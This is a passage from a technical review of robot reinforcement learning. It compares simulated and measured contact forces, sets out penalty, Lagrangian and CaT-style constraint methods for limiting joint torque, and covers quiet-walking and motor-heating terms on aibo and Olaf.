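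Yang and colleagues also replayed object handling in MuJoCo, PhysX and Newton with its GPU version of MuJoCo, but they had no measured contact forces for comparison. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured contact forces for one robot finger in *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*. They sent the same commands for three taps to MuJoCo and to the real finger, which tapped a surface fitted with a force sensor. The simulated force was typically off by 5.3 newtons, which is large for this hand because each finger later held a cardboard box with about 6 newtons. The researchers decided to train their force estimator on real measurements rather than simulated ones. The test covers only one finger and one sequence of taps, and its results don't show whether the errors came from the contact model or from how the finger's motors and flexibility were modelled.

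The comparisons for feet are closer but less precise. *TactileStep* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from pressure insoles on a Unitree G1 humanoid with foot forces from Isaac Sim as the robot went down stairs. The curves had similar ranges and trends, but some differences remained. The simulated and real peaks in the paper's later tests are not directly comparable, because it used the highest force during landing in simulation but the first rise of the force curve on the real robot.

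*ImpedanceMimic* (2026) compared a physics simulation of human movement with force-plate measurements and found mostly timing errors. In jumping, the simulation put almost no force on the foot in up to 13% of the readings where the plates measured a clear load. A landing penalty based on the simulated force would be close to zero at those moments.

Simulation matches measurement more easily for slow pressing on a soft surface, provided the surface is measured first. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), researchers pressed a robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a care manikin and tuned the simulated softness until force rose with depth as it did on the real manikin. They did not measure how the surface recovers when the arm pulls back.

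Engineers penalise many simulated forces that they cannot compare with measurements. *PRIME* (2026) checks its estimates of the G1's foot forces against MuJoCo because the real robot provided no force measurements at the corners of its feet. Joint reaction forces are even harder to measure. *Gait Generation Balancing Joint Load and Mobility for Legged Modular Robots* (2026) leaves the comparison between simulated and real joint loads to future work.

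### Engines since 2021

Acosta and colleagues found these errors in 2021 software, when Drake used a spring-and-damper formula to calculate each contact force directly from the overlap between two bodies. According to *Lodos* (2026), Drake and MuJoCo now both find contact forces by solving the same type of optimization problem. The 2021 study left out Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's simulator for large-scale training, because users could not adjust the softness of its contacts and it did poorly on the data.

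Simulators have changed mostly in speed since then. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) lists NVIDIA's PhysX-based simulators and GPU versions of MuJoCo as the main engines that run on graphics processors. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes Newton's MuJoCo solver as a full re-implementation of the original algorithms, so its users get the same soft contacts at higher speed.

Small numerical choices still affect simulated forces in current versions of MuJoCo. *GS-Playground* (2026) used it to simulate a gripper lifting and holding a cube, once with each of two integrators (the rules that turn accelerations into motion). The gripper held the cube both times, but the force supporting the cube oscillated strongly with one integrator and stayed nearly steady with the other.

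### Correct values and correct ranking

A policy can learn to be gentle from inaccurate simulated forces, because training compares actions with one another. Suppose two landings would really produce 300 and 100 newtons, but the simulator calculates 600 and 200. The softer landing still gets the smaller penalty, and if the penalty is proportional to force, halving its weight removes the error. Total penalties must be in the right order, and the weight must suit the simulator's scale.

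There is good evidence that simulators can rank finished policies better than they predict their scores. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 31 percentage points, yet the better of two policies also scored higher in simulation in 8 of 9 comparisons. *DREAM* (2026) found simulated success rates mostly 7 to 14 points too low, but its simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks. *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee--Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (2026) tested 25 controllers on each of three people, and the best one on the real prosthesis was always among the simulator's top five.

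Ranking errors matter more when the policies' real success rates are further apart. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses mean maximum rank violation, which weights each swapped pair by the real difference between the two policies. The one wrong choice in *YUBI-Real2Sim* was between policies with real success rates of 40% and 35%, so it would have lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points. All these results are about completing tasks, though, and a simulator that ranks policies well by success may not rank them well by force.

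In *Learning Pivoting Manipulation with Force and Vision Feedback Using Optimization-based Demonstrations*, Shirai, Ota and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot to tip a box upright by copying planned movements. The planned forces differed greatly in size from those in MuJoCo, so the reward compared only the direction of the push. This works for copying a movement, but a penalty for pushing too hard has to use the size of the force.

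A simulator can rank individual impacts correctly and still rank whole landings wrongly. Suppose a robot can land with one impact of 300 newtons or two of 200, and the penalty is the sum of the squared forces. The true penalties are 90,000 and 80,000, so two impacts are better. If a soft simulator calculates 200 newtons for the harder impact and 180 for each of the two weaker ones, the penalties become 40,000 and 64,800, and the robot learns to land with one impact.

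Differences between surfaces can also make a simulator rank impacts in the wrong order. Suppose a 1-kilogram object can land on a hard floor at 1 metre per second or on a mat at 1.5. If the floor acts as a spring with a stiffness of 1,000,000 newtons per metre and the mat as one of 10,000, the real peak forces are 1,000 newtons on the floor and 150 on the mat. A simulator that treats both surfaces as rigid, with a 5-millisecond step, calculates 200 and 300, so a policy penalized for those forces would avoid the mat.

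On sand, the choice of contact model can change whether a simulated walking robot speeds up or slows down under a heavier load. In *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026), speed changed irregularly with load under rigid contact, rose slightly under low friction, and fell steadily under MuJoCo's soft contact, so at most one of the three models can have the trend right.

Software faults are another cause. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced why simulated objects sometimes flew out of containers after a robot had put them down correctly. The physics engine, PhysX 5.3.1, could report an overlap of about 2 centimetres between a can and a thin basket wall that were not touching. It then removed the overlap in a single 4-millisecond step, which typically changed the can's speed by 4.4 metres per second. For a 10-gram can, that takes a force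 of about 11 newtons, or 110 times its weight. A contact penalty would penalise the robot for this force even if it had placed the can gently. Using the threshold from PhysX 5.4.0 almost eliminated the false contacts and corrected the simulated ranking of five robot models, which then matched their ranking on a real robot.

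## Limiting joint torque in a soccer-playing humanoid and a walking quadruped

Engineers can protect a robot's joints during training by subtracting a penalty for torque from the reward, or by setting a torque limit and training the policy to stay under it. Google DeepMind's soccer-playing humanoid is a well-known example of using a penalty. Some of the most detailed measurements of training with a limit come from Solo-12, a light four-legged research robot.

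### A knee penalty in robot soccer

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid in MuJoCo to play one-on-one soccer and then ran the policy on real robots. The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motors. During very dynamic walking and kicking, the impacts between the feet and the ground or the ball often broke gears in the knees, so the researchers added a penalty on knee torque.

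The paper describes this penalty in two ways. The main text defines it as the sum of torque peaks above 5 newton-metres at the knees, where MuJoCo calculates the torque from constraint forces, such as the force that keeps a foot from sinking into the floor. The simulated motors supply at most 4.1 newton-metres, so this version penalises impacts rather than the motors' own effort. The list of reward terms instead defines the penalty as the magnitude of the knee torque, which would also penalise the robot for standing with bent knees.

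The penalty has a weight of 0.01 and forward speed has a weight of 0.1. If the penalty is the plain torque, an extra newton-metre at the knees increases the total reward when it adds more than 0.1 metres per second of speed. A goal earns 1,000. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a load of 10 newton-metres at every step forever adds up to a discounted penalty of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, a hundredth of the reward for an immediate goal. The policy acts 40 times a second, so accepting that load would increase its total reward if it led to a goal within about 11 seconds that the robot could not otherwise score.

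Haarnoja and colleagues report that policies trained with this penalty and a bonus for staying upright rarely broke knee gears. The robots still walked at 0.57 metres per second, nearly three times as fast as with the scripted controller available for the OP3. But the paper gives no count of broken gears before or after, and it doesn't compare these policies with one trained without the torque term. The researchers had also added bumpers to the torso, modified the hips to spread loads more evenly and covered the pitch with rubber tiles. The hips, which the penalty did not cover, still worked loose, and the robots needed regular maintenance. The report about the knees is credible because it comes from the people who repaired them, but it doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

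### From a weight to a limit

A penalty's weight sets how much torque counts relative to the rest of the reward, so it doesn't guarantee that torque stays below a limit. Haarnoja and colleagues found their weights through an extensive search, and they suggest that constrained reinforcement learning, which uses limits, might find better solutions.

Engineers also have to readjust the weights when they add a new term. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated robot meant to trot forward at 1 metre per second. At first it scraped its body on the ground, slipped and did not trot. Correcting this with penalties took nine rounds of training, and the weight on body contact had to rise from 1 to 10,000. A weight of 10,000 on slipping reduced the slipping but also cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so the team lowered that weight to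 1,000. The penalty for a wrong gait then made the slipping slightly worse again. With limits, the team needed three rounds, one for each problem. Kim and colleagues built this example to show the advantage of limits, and a luckier engineer might have guessed the weights sooner. Still, a slip limit of 0.1 metres per second is much easier to choose than a weight of 1,000.

The constrained problem keeps the hidden cost out of the reward:

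maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of the cost, and d is the limit. Each additional cost has its own limit. Few engineers have an intuition for discounted sums, so Kim and colleagues set a limit D on the average cost per step and convert it with d = D / (1 − γ). With D = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, d is 2.5.

The robot in the earlier example can drop a plate, for a task reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or lower it gently, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. If the cost is limited to 1, a robot that has to choose one action must lower the plate, even if the reward for dropping it rises to 20. With a penalty instead of a limit, the weight on the cost must be above 0.57 for the robot to prefer lowering the plate, and above 3.4 if the reward for dropping it rises to 20.

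### Rare peaks within an average limit

However, the limit applies to the expected cost, and a policy can mix its actions. If the robot lowers six of every seven plates and drops the other, its average cost is (6 × 0.5 + 4) / 7 = 1, exactly the limit. Its average reward is 8.3, compared with 8 for lowering every plate. The best solution to the constrained problem is therefore to drop one plate in seven.

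A constraint on average torque can still allow damaging peaks. Suppose it allows an average excess of 0.1 newton-metres over a motor's limit. A robot can satisfy it by exceeding the limit by 0.1 newton-metres all the time, or by 50 newton-metres on one control step in 500. At 50 control steps a second, the second robot severely overloads the motor every 10 seconds, and a single overload may be enough to strip a gear.

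Engineers can instead limit how often the torque is too high, which Kim and colleagues call a probabilistic constraint. The penalty is zero inside the permitted range and a fixed amount outside it, so the average penalty measures the share of time outside. But an excess of 0.1 newton-metres counts as much as an excess of 50, and allowing excessive torque 0.5% of the time still permits it for one time step every 4 seconds. To rule out destructive peaks, engineers need a limit that applies at every time step, or at least a penalty that rises steeply with the size of the excess.

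### Lagrange multipliers

The oldest way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty and let the training procedure find the weight. The weight, λ (lambda), is the Lagrange multiplier, and the policy maximises

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

After each round of training, the procedure updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

where η (eta) is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The table applies this to the plate, with a limit of 1, a step size of 0.1 and a robot that always takes the better action for the current multiplier.

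| Round | λ | Better action | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Drop | 4 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | Drop | 4 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | Lower | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Drop | 4 | +0.30 |
| 5 | 0.85 | Lower | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.80 to 0.60 | Lower | 0.5 | −0.05 each |
| 11 | 0.55 | Drop | 4 | +0.30 |

From round 4 on, a pattern of one drop and six gentle placements repeats every seven rounds. The average cost is 1, as the limit requires, but an engineer who stops training at round 11 gets a robot that drops plates. A real policy changes gradually, so the swings are usually smoother. Even so, Kim and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as often unstable in training and sensitive to settings such as the starting multiplier.

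More constraints make this worse. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) explains that the corrections for different constraints can cancel out, so that the policy hardly changes, or reinforce one another, so that the multipliers oscillate. Its method separates the overlapping corrections before each update. The problem is acute for a walking robot because torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and foot force all tend to rise together.

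### Kim and colleagues' barrier and its 11 constraints

Kim and colleagues use an interior-point method, which keeps the policy inside the limits by making the objective drop steeply near them. With one constraint, the policy maximises

J_R(π) + (1/t) log(d − J_C(π))

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. The barrier's pull on the policy is 1 / (t × margin), where the margin is the distance left to the limit, so a larger t lets the policy get closer to the limit before the barrier has much effect. With t = 100, the value in the paper, the pull is 0.01 at a margin of 1, 0.1 at a margin of 0.1, and 1 at a margin of 0.01.

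Beyond the limit the logarithm has no value, which is a problem at the start of training, when the robot falls over and breaks most of its limits. Kim and colleagues therefore use a temporary limit that is always slightly above the current cost:

temporary limit = max(d, J_C(π) + αd)

They set α (alpha) to 0.02. If the true limit is 1 and the current cost is 5, the temporary limit is 5.02. The policy is then inside the temporary limit by 0.02, where the barrier pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5. As the cost falls, the temporary limit falls with it until the true limit applies instead.

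The settings t and α need careful tuning. When Kim and colleagues made either one ten times larger, the body's unwanted motion (such as bobbing and rolling) reached about 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. Setting t to 10 kept every constrained quantity well within its limit, but the robot followed speed commands less closely.

The walking robots are trained with 11 constraints. Six are probabilistic and cover joint angle, joint speed, joint torque, contact between the ground and anything but the feet, the height and tilt of the body, and the timing of the gait. The other five limit the averages of unwanted body motion, the speed of feet that should be still, foot clearance, maximum foot height, and the difference between left and right. Only three terms remain in the reward, for following commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. Torque is therefore both penalized in the reward and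 constrained to a range taken from the motor's specifications.

Kim and colleagues trained policies in simulation for six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. They adapted some limits to each body but had to retune only one reward weight. They then ran two of the four-legged robots outdoors, on slippery hills, stairs and piles of leaves, and recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from one of them, Raibo. In that recording, the torque cost was 0.002, compared with 0.001 in simulation and a limit of 0.025.

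Each of Raibo's 12 joints adds one twelfth to the cost when its torque is out of range, so a cost of 0.002 means that 0.2% of the joint readings were out of range. Over 25 minutes, that is 36 seconds of excess torque if it all occurred in one joint, or 3 seconds per joint if spread evenly. The limit of 0.025 is loose, since it would let one joint exceed its range 30% of the time.

These are good results for a real robot on rough ground, but they are weaker evidence that the torque constraint produced them. Raibo stayed so far inside the limit that the barrier would have had little effect, and the reward also discouraged high torque. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy without the torque constraint for comparison. They also set no limit on foot force, and they checked only joint angle, speed and torque on the real robot, because its sensors can observe those.

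### Constraints as Terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, a method whose name is short for Constraints as Terminations, aim to avoid violations at every step instead of keeping a long-run average low. Each violation reduces the value of everything the robot could earn afterwards. The reduction depends on a termination probability δ (delta):

δ = max over i of pᵢ × clip(cᵢ⁺ / cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 0, 1)

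For constraint i, cᵢ⁺ is the excess over the limit at this step, or zero if there is none. The running maximum cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a moving average of the largest excess in each recent batch of training data. The clip keeps their ratio between 0 and 1, and the engineer chooses the ceiling pᵢ.

Solo-12's torque limit is 3 newton-metres per joint. If a knee applies 3.5 newton-metres, it exceeds the limit by 0.5. If the running maximum excess is 2 newton-metres and the termination probability is capped at 0.25, the probability at this step is 0.25 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.0625. Training multiplies the reward at this step and all later steps by 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375. If the knee stays at 3.5 newton-metres for ten steps, a fifth of a second, later rewards keep 0.9375¹⁰, or about 52%, of their value. With an excess of 2 newton-metres, they would keep under 6%.

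When the simulated robot exceeds a limit, it keeps walking but its rewards shrink, so it can still learn how to get back under the limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues also tried removing all later reward after any violation, and the robot learned nothing. They suggest that an untrained robot always breaks at least one of its more than 60 limits, so it never receives any reward to learn from.

CaT still trades violations against reward, but more robustly than a fixed weight does. With a ceiling of 0.25, one step at the largest excess removes a quarter of all future reward, so it is worthwhile only if it raises that reward by more than a third, whether the future reward is 10 or 10,000. The running maximum also makes training stricter as the policy improves. Once the largest excess has fallen to 0.5 newton-metres, an excess of that size has a termination probability of 0.25 instead of 0.0625.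 One weakness is that CaT counts only the worst violation at each step, so a robot that is already well over its torque limit can exceed its speed limit without further penalty.

For most constraints, including torque, Chane-Sane and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore before the constraints tightened. They used a ceiling of 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for foot forces above 50 newtons, which they call hard constraints. Even with this ceiling, the formula removes only half of the future reward when a foot force's excess is half the running maximum. Like the damage threshold for the plate in *OopsieVerse*, the 50-newton limit depends on the simulator's contact settings.

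Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* that CaT also works badly with ordinary penalties. Multiplying by 1 − δ shrinks negative rewards as well as positive ones. A penalty of −2 becomes −1.5 when δ is 0.25 and disappears when δ is 1, so the robot is penalised less for wasting power when it breaks a limit. They solve this by replacing each penalty with a positive reward for the opposite behaviour, such as using little power.

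### Torque measured on Solo-12

Chane-Sane and colleagues first compared methods in simulation on flat ground, training each one four times from different random starting points. The robot trained with CaT had at least one joint over the torque limit 0.5% of the time and earned an average reward of 682.9. With N-P3O, the main alternative, the robot exceeded the limit 8% of the time and earned 593.2. N-P3O is their own version of a method that penalises a quantity only while it is above its limit, and it learned well only after they turned two of its constraints into rewards. A better-tuned version might do better, but the gap is large.

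CaT policies then controlled the real robot over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Each policy made 10 attempts at each obstacle, for a total of 40 per obstacle. One version of the training rewarded following the speed command, while the other treated it as a constraint like the rest.

| Obstacle | Success, speed as reward | Time over torque limit | Success, speed as constraint | Time over torque limit |
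|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The real robot averaged 0.5%, matching the simulated figure even though the real obstacles were harder than flat ground. This is some of the clearest evidence that a torque limit learned in simulation can hold on hardware. The measure is also stricter than the one for Raibo, because a step counts as over the limit if even one joint exceeds it.

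There was still a trade-off between succeeding and staying within the torque limit. With a speed constraint, the robot succeeded twice as often on the sideways stairs but was over the torque limit six times as long. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that this version explored riskier movements to meet the speed constraint, while the version without it often would not climb. A third version, with the same torque limit, also had to keep a neat walking style on the obstacles, with its body level. It was over the torque limit 3.7% of the time and succeeded in only 34.4% of attempts. How well a policy stays within one limit therefore depends on what else it is trained to do.

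The percentages do not show how large the violations were. In a recording of one 24-centimetre climb, the knee torques stayed within the limit, but across all attempts on the platform the robot exceeded it 1.1% of the time. At 50 commands a second, that is one control step about every 2 seconds, and the excess could be 0.1 newton-metres or several. The researchers did not report the real foot forces, so it is not known whether the 50-newton limit held outside the simulator. The torques also measure only the motors' effort, not the load that an impact puts on the gears. Such loads are less of a danger to Solo-12 than to most robots because its low-friction gears let the foot push the motor back easily, which reduces the force of the impact.

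### A limit nobody set

In *SoloParkour*, a second paper from the same laboratory, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl using images from a depth camera. They first trained a policy with privileged information about the shape of the terrain, then used its experience to train a second policy that has only the camera and the joint and body sensors. CaT enforced the limits in both stages.

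In simulation, the camera policy exceeded the torque limit less than 4% of the time on most levels of difficulty. When the researchers removed the constraints from the second stage, the robot completed more of the terrain but broke its limits far more often, which shows that the constraints worked but reduced performance. The work on the soccer robot and Raibo lacks this comparison. The figures include only successful runs, so they leave out falls and failed climbs.

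The researchers changed how CaT treats peaks by taking the square root of each excess before calculating the termination probability. For an excess of 0.5 newton-metres and a largest excess of 2, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the termination probability doubles to 0.125. The change stops one extreme value in a batch from making all the smaller violations negligible, but it also narrows the difference in termination probability between a small excess and a huge one.

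The real Solo-12 climbed a 40-centimetre step, one and a half times its own height, and leapt a 35-centimetre gap. It succeeded in 85% of attempts overall. *SoloParkour* gives no torque measurements from these runs. It reports that the policy respected the motor limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could safely supply, which probably damaged them. Neither the simulator nor the constraints included the battery. Twelve motors can overload the battery together even when each stays within its own limit, so the engineers would have needed a separate limit on the total current.

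### Newer work with torque and force limits

Engineers can cap motor torque directly, unlike most of the quantities they penalize in training. A simulator or motor controller can limit it to 3 newton-metres, for example. The force under a foot can't be capped this way because it depends on the robot's whole movement and the ground. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) makes this distinction and uses CaT-style terminations for limits that a simulator can't impose directly, such as those on ground forces. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) limits both torque and foot force for Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet.

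Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also limited both quantities, though only in simulation. Their four-legged robot, which has an arm, walked on rough ground under lunar gravity. Compared with training without constraints, their method cut the time the robot spent over its soft limits by up to about a factor of ten. Peak foot force was a hard constraint, and they recorded no violations of it. They also tested the robot on simulated lunar soil that was softer than the training ground, which is a useful check on whether the limits hold on a different surface. However, soft soil usually lowers impact forces, so harder ground would have tested the foot-force limit more severely.

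Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, modify CaT so that the robot gets a warning before it reaches a limit. In the original method, a joint at 99% of its limit pays nothing, so the policy has no reason to keep a margin for the differences between simulation and reality. In their version, the termination probability starts to rise at 70% of the limit. Between 70% and 100% it is

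δ = p × (1 − (1 − u)²)

where p is the ceiling and u runs from 0 at the start of the warning zone to 1 at the limit. For the legs of a Unitree G1 humanoid, the torque limit is 20 newton-metres and p is 0.25. A leg joint at 17 newton-metres is halfway through the zone, so u is 0.5 and δ is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. This is a heavy charge for a torque that is still allowed, and the real working limit is probably closer to 14 newton-metres. Unlike the logarithm in Kim and colleagues' barrier, the formula stays finite at the limit, so training can start from a robot that breaks every rule.

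On the real G1, the arms' commands changed 2.5 times less abruptly with this method than with a policy that used smoothness penalties, and the arms' joint acceleration fell by a factor of about 2.2. The hardware results do not include how often the joints exceeded their torque limits. Panchal and colleagues chose those limits to get smooth motion, based on measurements of how an ordinary walking policy moves, and set the arms' limit at 4 newton-metres. The limits therefore have little to do with damage. A limit chosen to protect a gearbox would have to come from tests of the gearbox.

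Their paper also compares several methods on one robot, which is rare, though only in simulation and only for smoothness. CaT and a barrier method performed about equally well on the arms, and both were close to a policy with well-chosen smoothness penalties. Lagrangian methods are also still used. According to Panchal and colleagues, *ECO* (2026) uses one to limit a humanoid's energy use and keep its steps symmetrical.

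None of these methods guarantees that a policy will stay within its limits. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) notes that no constrained method yet guarantees near-zero violations, especially during learning. Violations during learning are harmless in a simulator, but they matter for the few robots that learn to walk on real hardware.

Engineers can add protection by keeping the limits active after training. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) places an optimiser between the policy and the motors of a six-legged robot. The policy proposes a movement, and the optimiser uses a mathematical model of the robot to find motor commands that produce that movement within hard and soft limits. The paper reports tests on snowy slopes and stairs. Such a system can reject an excessive torque that never occurred in training, which the policies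 for Solo-12 and Raibo cannot do by themselves. But it can act only on forces that its model predicts, so an unexpected impact can still overload a joint.

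## Quieter footsteps and cooler motors in two small robots

A robot can stay within its torque limits and still walk loudly. The usual physics simulators do not calculate sound, and the contact forces they calculate depend on the time step and the softness of the contact. Engineers who want quiet footsteps therefore penalise a proxy, such as how fast a foot lands. Sony's robot dog aibo and Disney's walking robot snowman Olaf both became quieter this way. Olaf's neck motors also overheated, so its engineers added a formula for motor heating to the simulation.

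### Foot speed on aibo

Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* that loud walking is one of the main concerns of aibo's users. The robot has no force or torque sensors, only a switch in each foot that detects contact with the ground. The researchers used the foot's speed at contact as a proxy for noise, because a faster foot lands with more kinetic energy, some of which becomes sound. The simulator can calculate this speed from the leg's motion without knowing how stiff the floor is.

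The penalty is a weight times the square of the foot's velocity at contact. Two smaller penalties apply to joint acceleration and the body's angular acceleration, because sudden changes in either often followed a loud step. The policy also controls how stiffly each leg joint holds its target angle. In a recording of the trained robot, the joints of one front leg soften just before the foot lands, and the shoulder then stiffens to support the body.

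Training has two stages. The weight on contact velocity starts at 5, so the robot can first learn to walk, even if noisily. Once the combined reward for following speed and turning commands passes 1.5, the weight rises to 25 and the two smaller penalties double.

### Why some policies stood still

With the higher weights from the start, aibo never learned to walk, probably because almost all its early attempts were clumsy and standing still gave a better return. Following the speed and turning commands perfectly earns a reward of 1 per step for each. A foot landing at 0.417 metres per second, the average for an ordinary policy, incurs a penalty of 25 × 0.417² = 4.3 at the moment of contact. A robot that stands still gets no contact penalty, and it still earns the full turning reward whenever the command is to go straight.

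With the lower weight, the penalty for the same landing is only 0.87. Once the robot can walk, small changes in its gait can reduce the landing speed, and at 0.123 metres per second the penalty is only 0.38 even with the higher weight.

The schedule was not enough by itself. When Watanabe and colleagues removed the foot switches, the robot fell often at the start of the second stage and then stopped walking. They suspect that it lacked the information to stiffen its legs at the right moment. Keeping the lower weights throughout training produced a robot that walked, but with only about half the noise reduction.

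Penalties on movement can cause similar behaviour in other tasks. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot earned its main reward for being at a target at the end of an episode, and its penalties were larger while it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run, so the researchers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target. The risk of falling can have the same effect. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that policies trained from scratch tend to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams.

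### aibo's microphone and slope tests

In simulation, the average contact velocity fell from 0.417 metres per second with the ordinary policy to 0.123 with the quiet one, which cuts the kinetic energy of a landing foot by more than 90%. The researchers then measured the real robot's sound with a microphone in its head, about 10 centimetres from the feet. At the same walking speeds, the quiet policy made less noise than the ordinary policy and both of Sony's own controllers, including one designed for quiet walking. The sound levels are relative to a reference signal, so they show which controller is quieter but not how loud aibo would be across a room.

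This is good evidence that the method as a whole works, but weaker evidence that contact velocity is the right proxy, because the two learned policies also differed in how they controlled joint stiffness, in their training schedules and in the other noise penalties.

The quiet policy was the worst climber of the controllers tested. The researchers gave aibo 20 seconds to cross a half-metre slope at increasing angles, and the ordinary policy did best, managing 7 degrees. When they raised the maximum terrain height in training from 1 to 3 centimetres, the quiet policy climbed about as well as the ordinary one and was still the third quietest in the comparison.

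### Quiet walking on other robots

Cao, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Acoustic Noise*, give a more exact reason for penalising foot speed. The amplitude of an impact sound is roughly proportional to the square root of the impact energy, and therefore to the speed of the foot. Each tenfold increase in sound pressure adds 20 decibels. If the relationship held exactly, aibo's drop in contact velocity would make each footstep 20 × log₁₀(0.417 / 0.123) = 10.6 decibels quieter.

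The penalty on downward foot speed grows during each step, from a factor of 1 when the foot lifts off to 2.7 when it lands, so the foot can still move quickly in the air. On a real Unitree Go1 commanded to walk at 0.5 metres per second, the average noise on wood, carpet and tiles fell from 72.6 to 64.8 decibels. The fan alone produces about 55 decibels. An operator can adjust a number between 0 and 1 to trade quietness against speed.

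Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *QuietPaw*, combine landing speed and simulated contact force into one value and constrain it to stay under a limit that a user can change without retraining. They intend the value to rise steeply with force and speed, but the formula in the paper makes it fall as either one rises, so the formula probably contains a sign error.

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QuietWalk*, object that penalising contact velocity alone often makes a robot less agile and less stable. In simulation, they instead penalise the force predicted by a network, rather than the force the simulator calculates. They trained the network on recordings of a real humanoid walking with pressure insoles under its feet, to predict the vertical force on each foot from the motion of the joints. Its typical error on new recordings was about 14 newtons. However, the insoles gave a reading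 only every 20 milliseconds, so the training data could easily have missed the sharpest part of an impact.

Hu and colleagues also began with a small penalty weight and raised it gradually. When the real robot walked at 1.2 metres per second, mean noise fell by 7.2 decibels and peak noise by 5.0, averaged over four floors. Shoes and floors made a bigger difference. With the same policy, the robot was nearly 20 decibels louder in high heels on wood than in sneakers on a yoga mat.

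### Olaf's footsteps

Olaf is 89 centimetres tall, weighs 15 kilograms and copies a walk designed by animators. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, wanted to remove its harsh footsteps because they spoiled the illusion of a living character. Their penalty is a small weight times

min(Δv², Δv_max²)

summed over both feet. Here Δv is the change in a foot's vertical velocity from one simulation step to the next, and Δv_max is a cap.

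If a foot comes down at 0.5 metres per second and the floor stops it in a single time step, the penalty before weighting is 0.5² = 0.25. If the leg slows it evenly over ten time steps, the total is 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, a tenth as much. The penalty therefore encourages the policy to slow the foot before it lands. When the foot stops within one time step, the penalty is also the same however long that step is, whereas the calculated force would change.

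The cap protects training from errors in the physics engine, which can produce very large velocity changes when it resolves a contact. Without a cap, a false jump of 4.4 metres per second, like the one that threw simulated cans out of a basket in PhysX, would add a penalty of 19.4, as much as 77 of the hard landings above. Müller and colleagues warn that such values can destabilise the critic. But the cap also means that once an impact reaches it, a harder impact adds no further penalty.

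On the real robot, the new term lowered the mean sound level by 13.5 decibels over a five-minute run, a reduction in sound pressure of almost a factor of five. This comparison isolates the penalty's effect better than aibo's, because the researchers added only this term to the baseline. The feet also landed at lower peak speeds, and the walk stayed close to the animation, though the policy smoothed out small details such as a dip of the foot in mid-step.

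### Heat in Olaf's neck

Olaf has a large, heavy head on a slim neck, which leaves room only for small motors, and a costume covers them. Most of a motor's heat comes from current in its windings and grows with the square of the current, and so roughly with the square of the torque. Müller and colleagues added this model to the simulation:

dT/dt = −a(T − T_ambient) + bτ²

T is the motor's temperature and τ its torque. The first term is cooling, which speeds up as the motor gets hotter relative to its surroundings, and the second is heating. The researchers fitted the three constants to 20 minutes of data from the robot and got a = 0.038, b = 0.377 and T_ambient = 43.94 °C. This ambient temperature is much warmer than a normal room, but plausible for the inside of a costume.

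Under a steady torque, the motor warms until cooling balances heating. Setting dT/dt to zero gives

T = T_ambient + (b/a)τ² = 43.94 + 9.92τ²

The motor's final temperature is 80 °C when the square of the torque is (80 − 43.94) / 9.92 = 3.63, so the torque is 1.9 newton-metres. A steady 2.7 newton-metres would eventually heat the motor to about 116 °C, and it would pass 100 °C within about 40 seconds of starting at 44 °C.

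### Limiting the rate of heating

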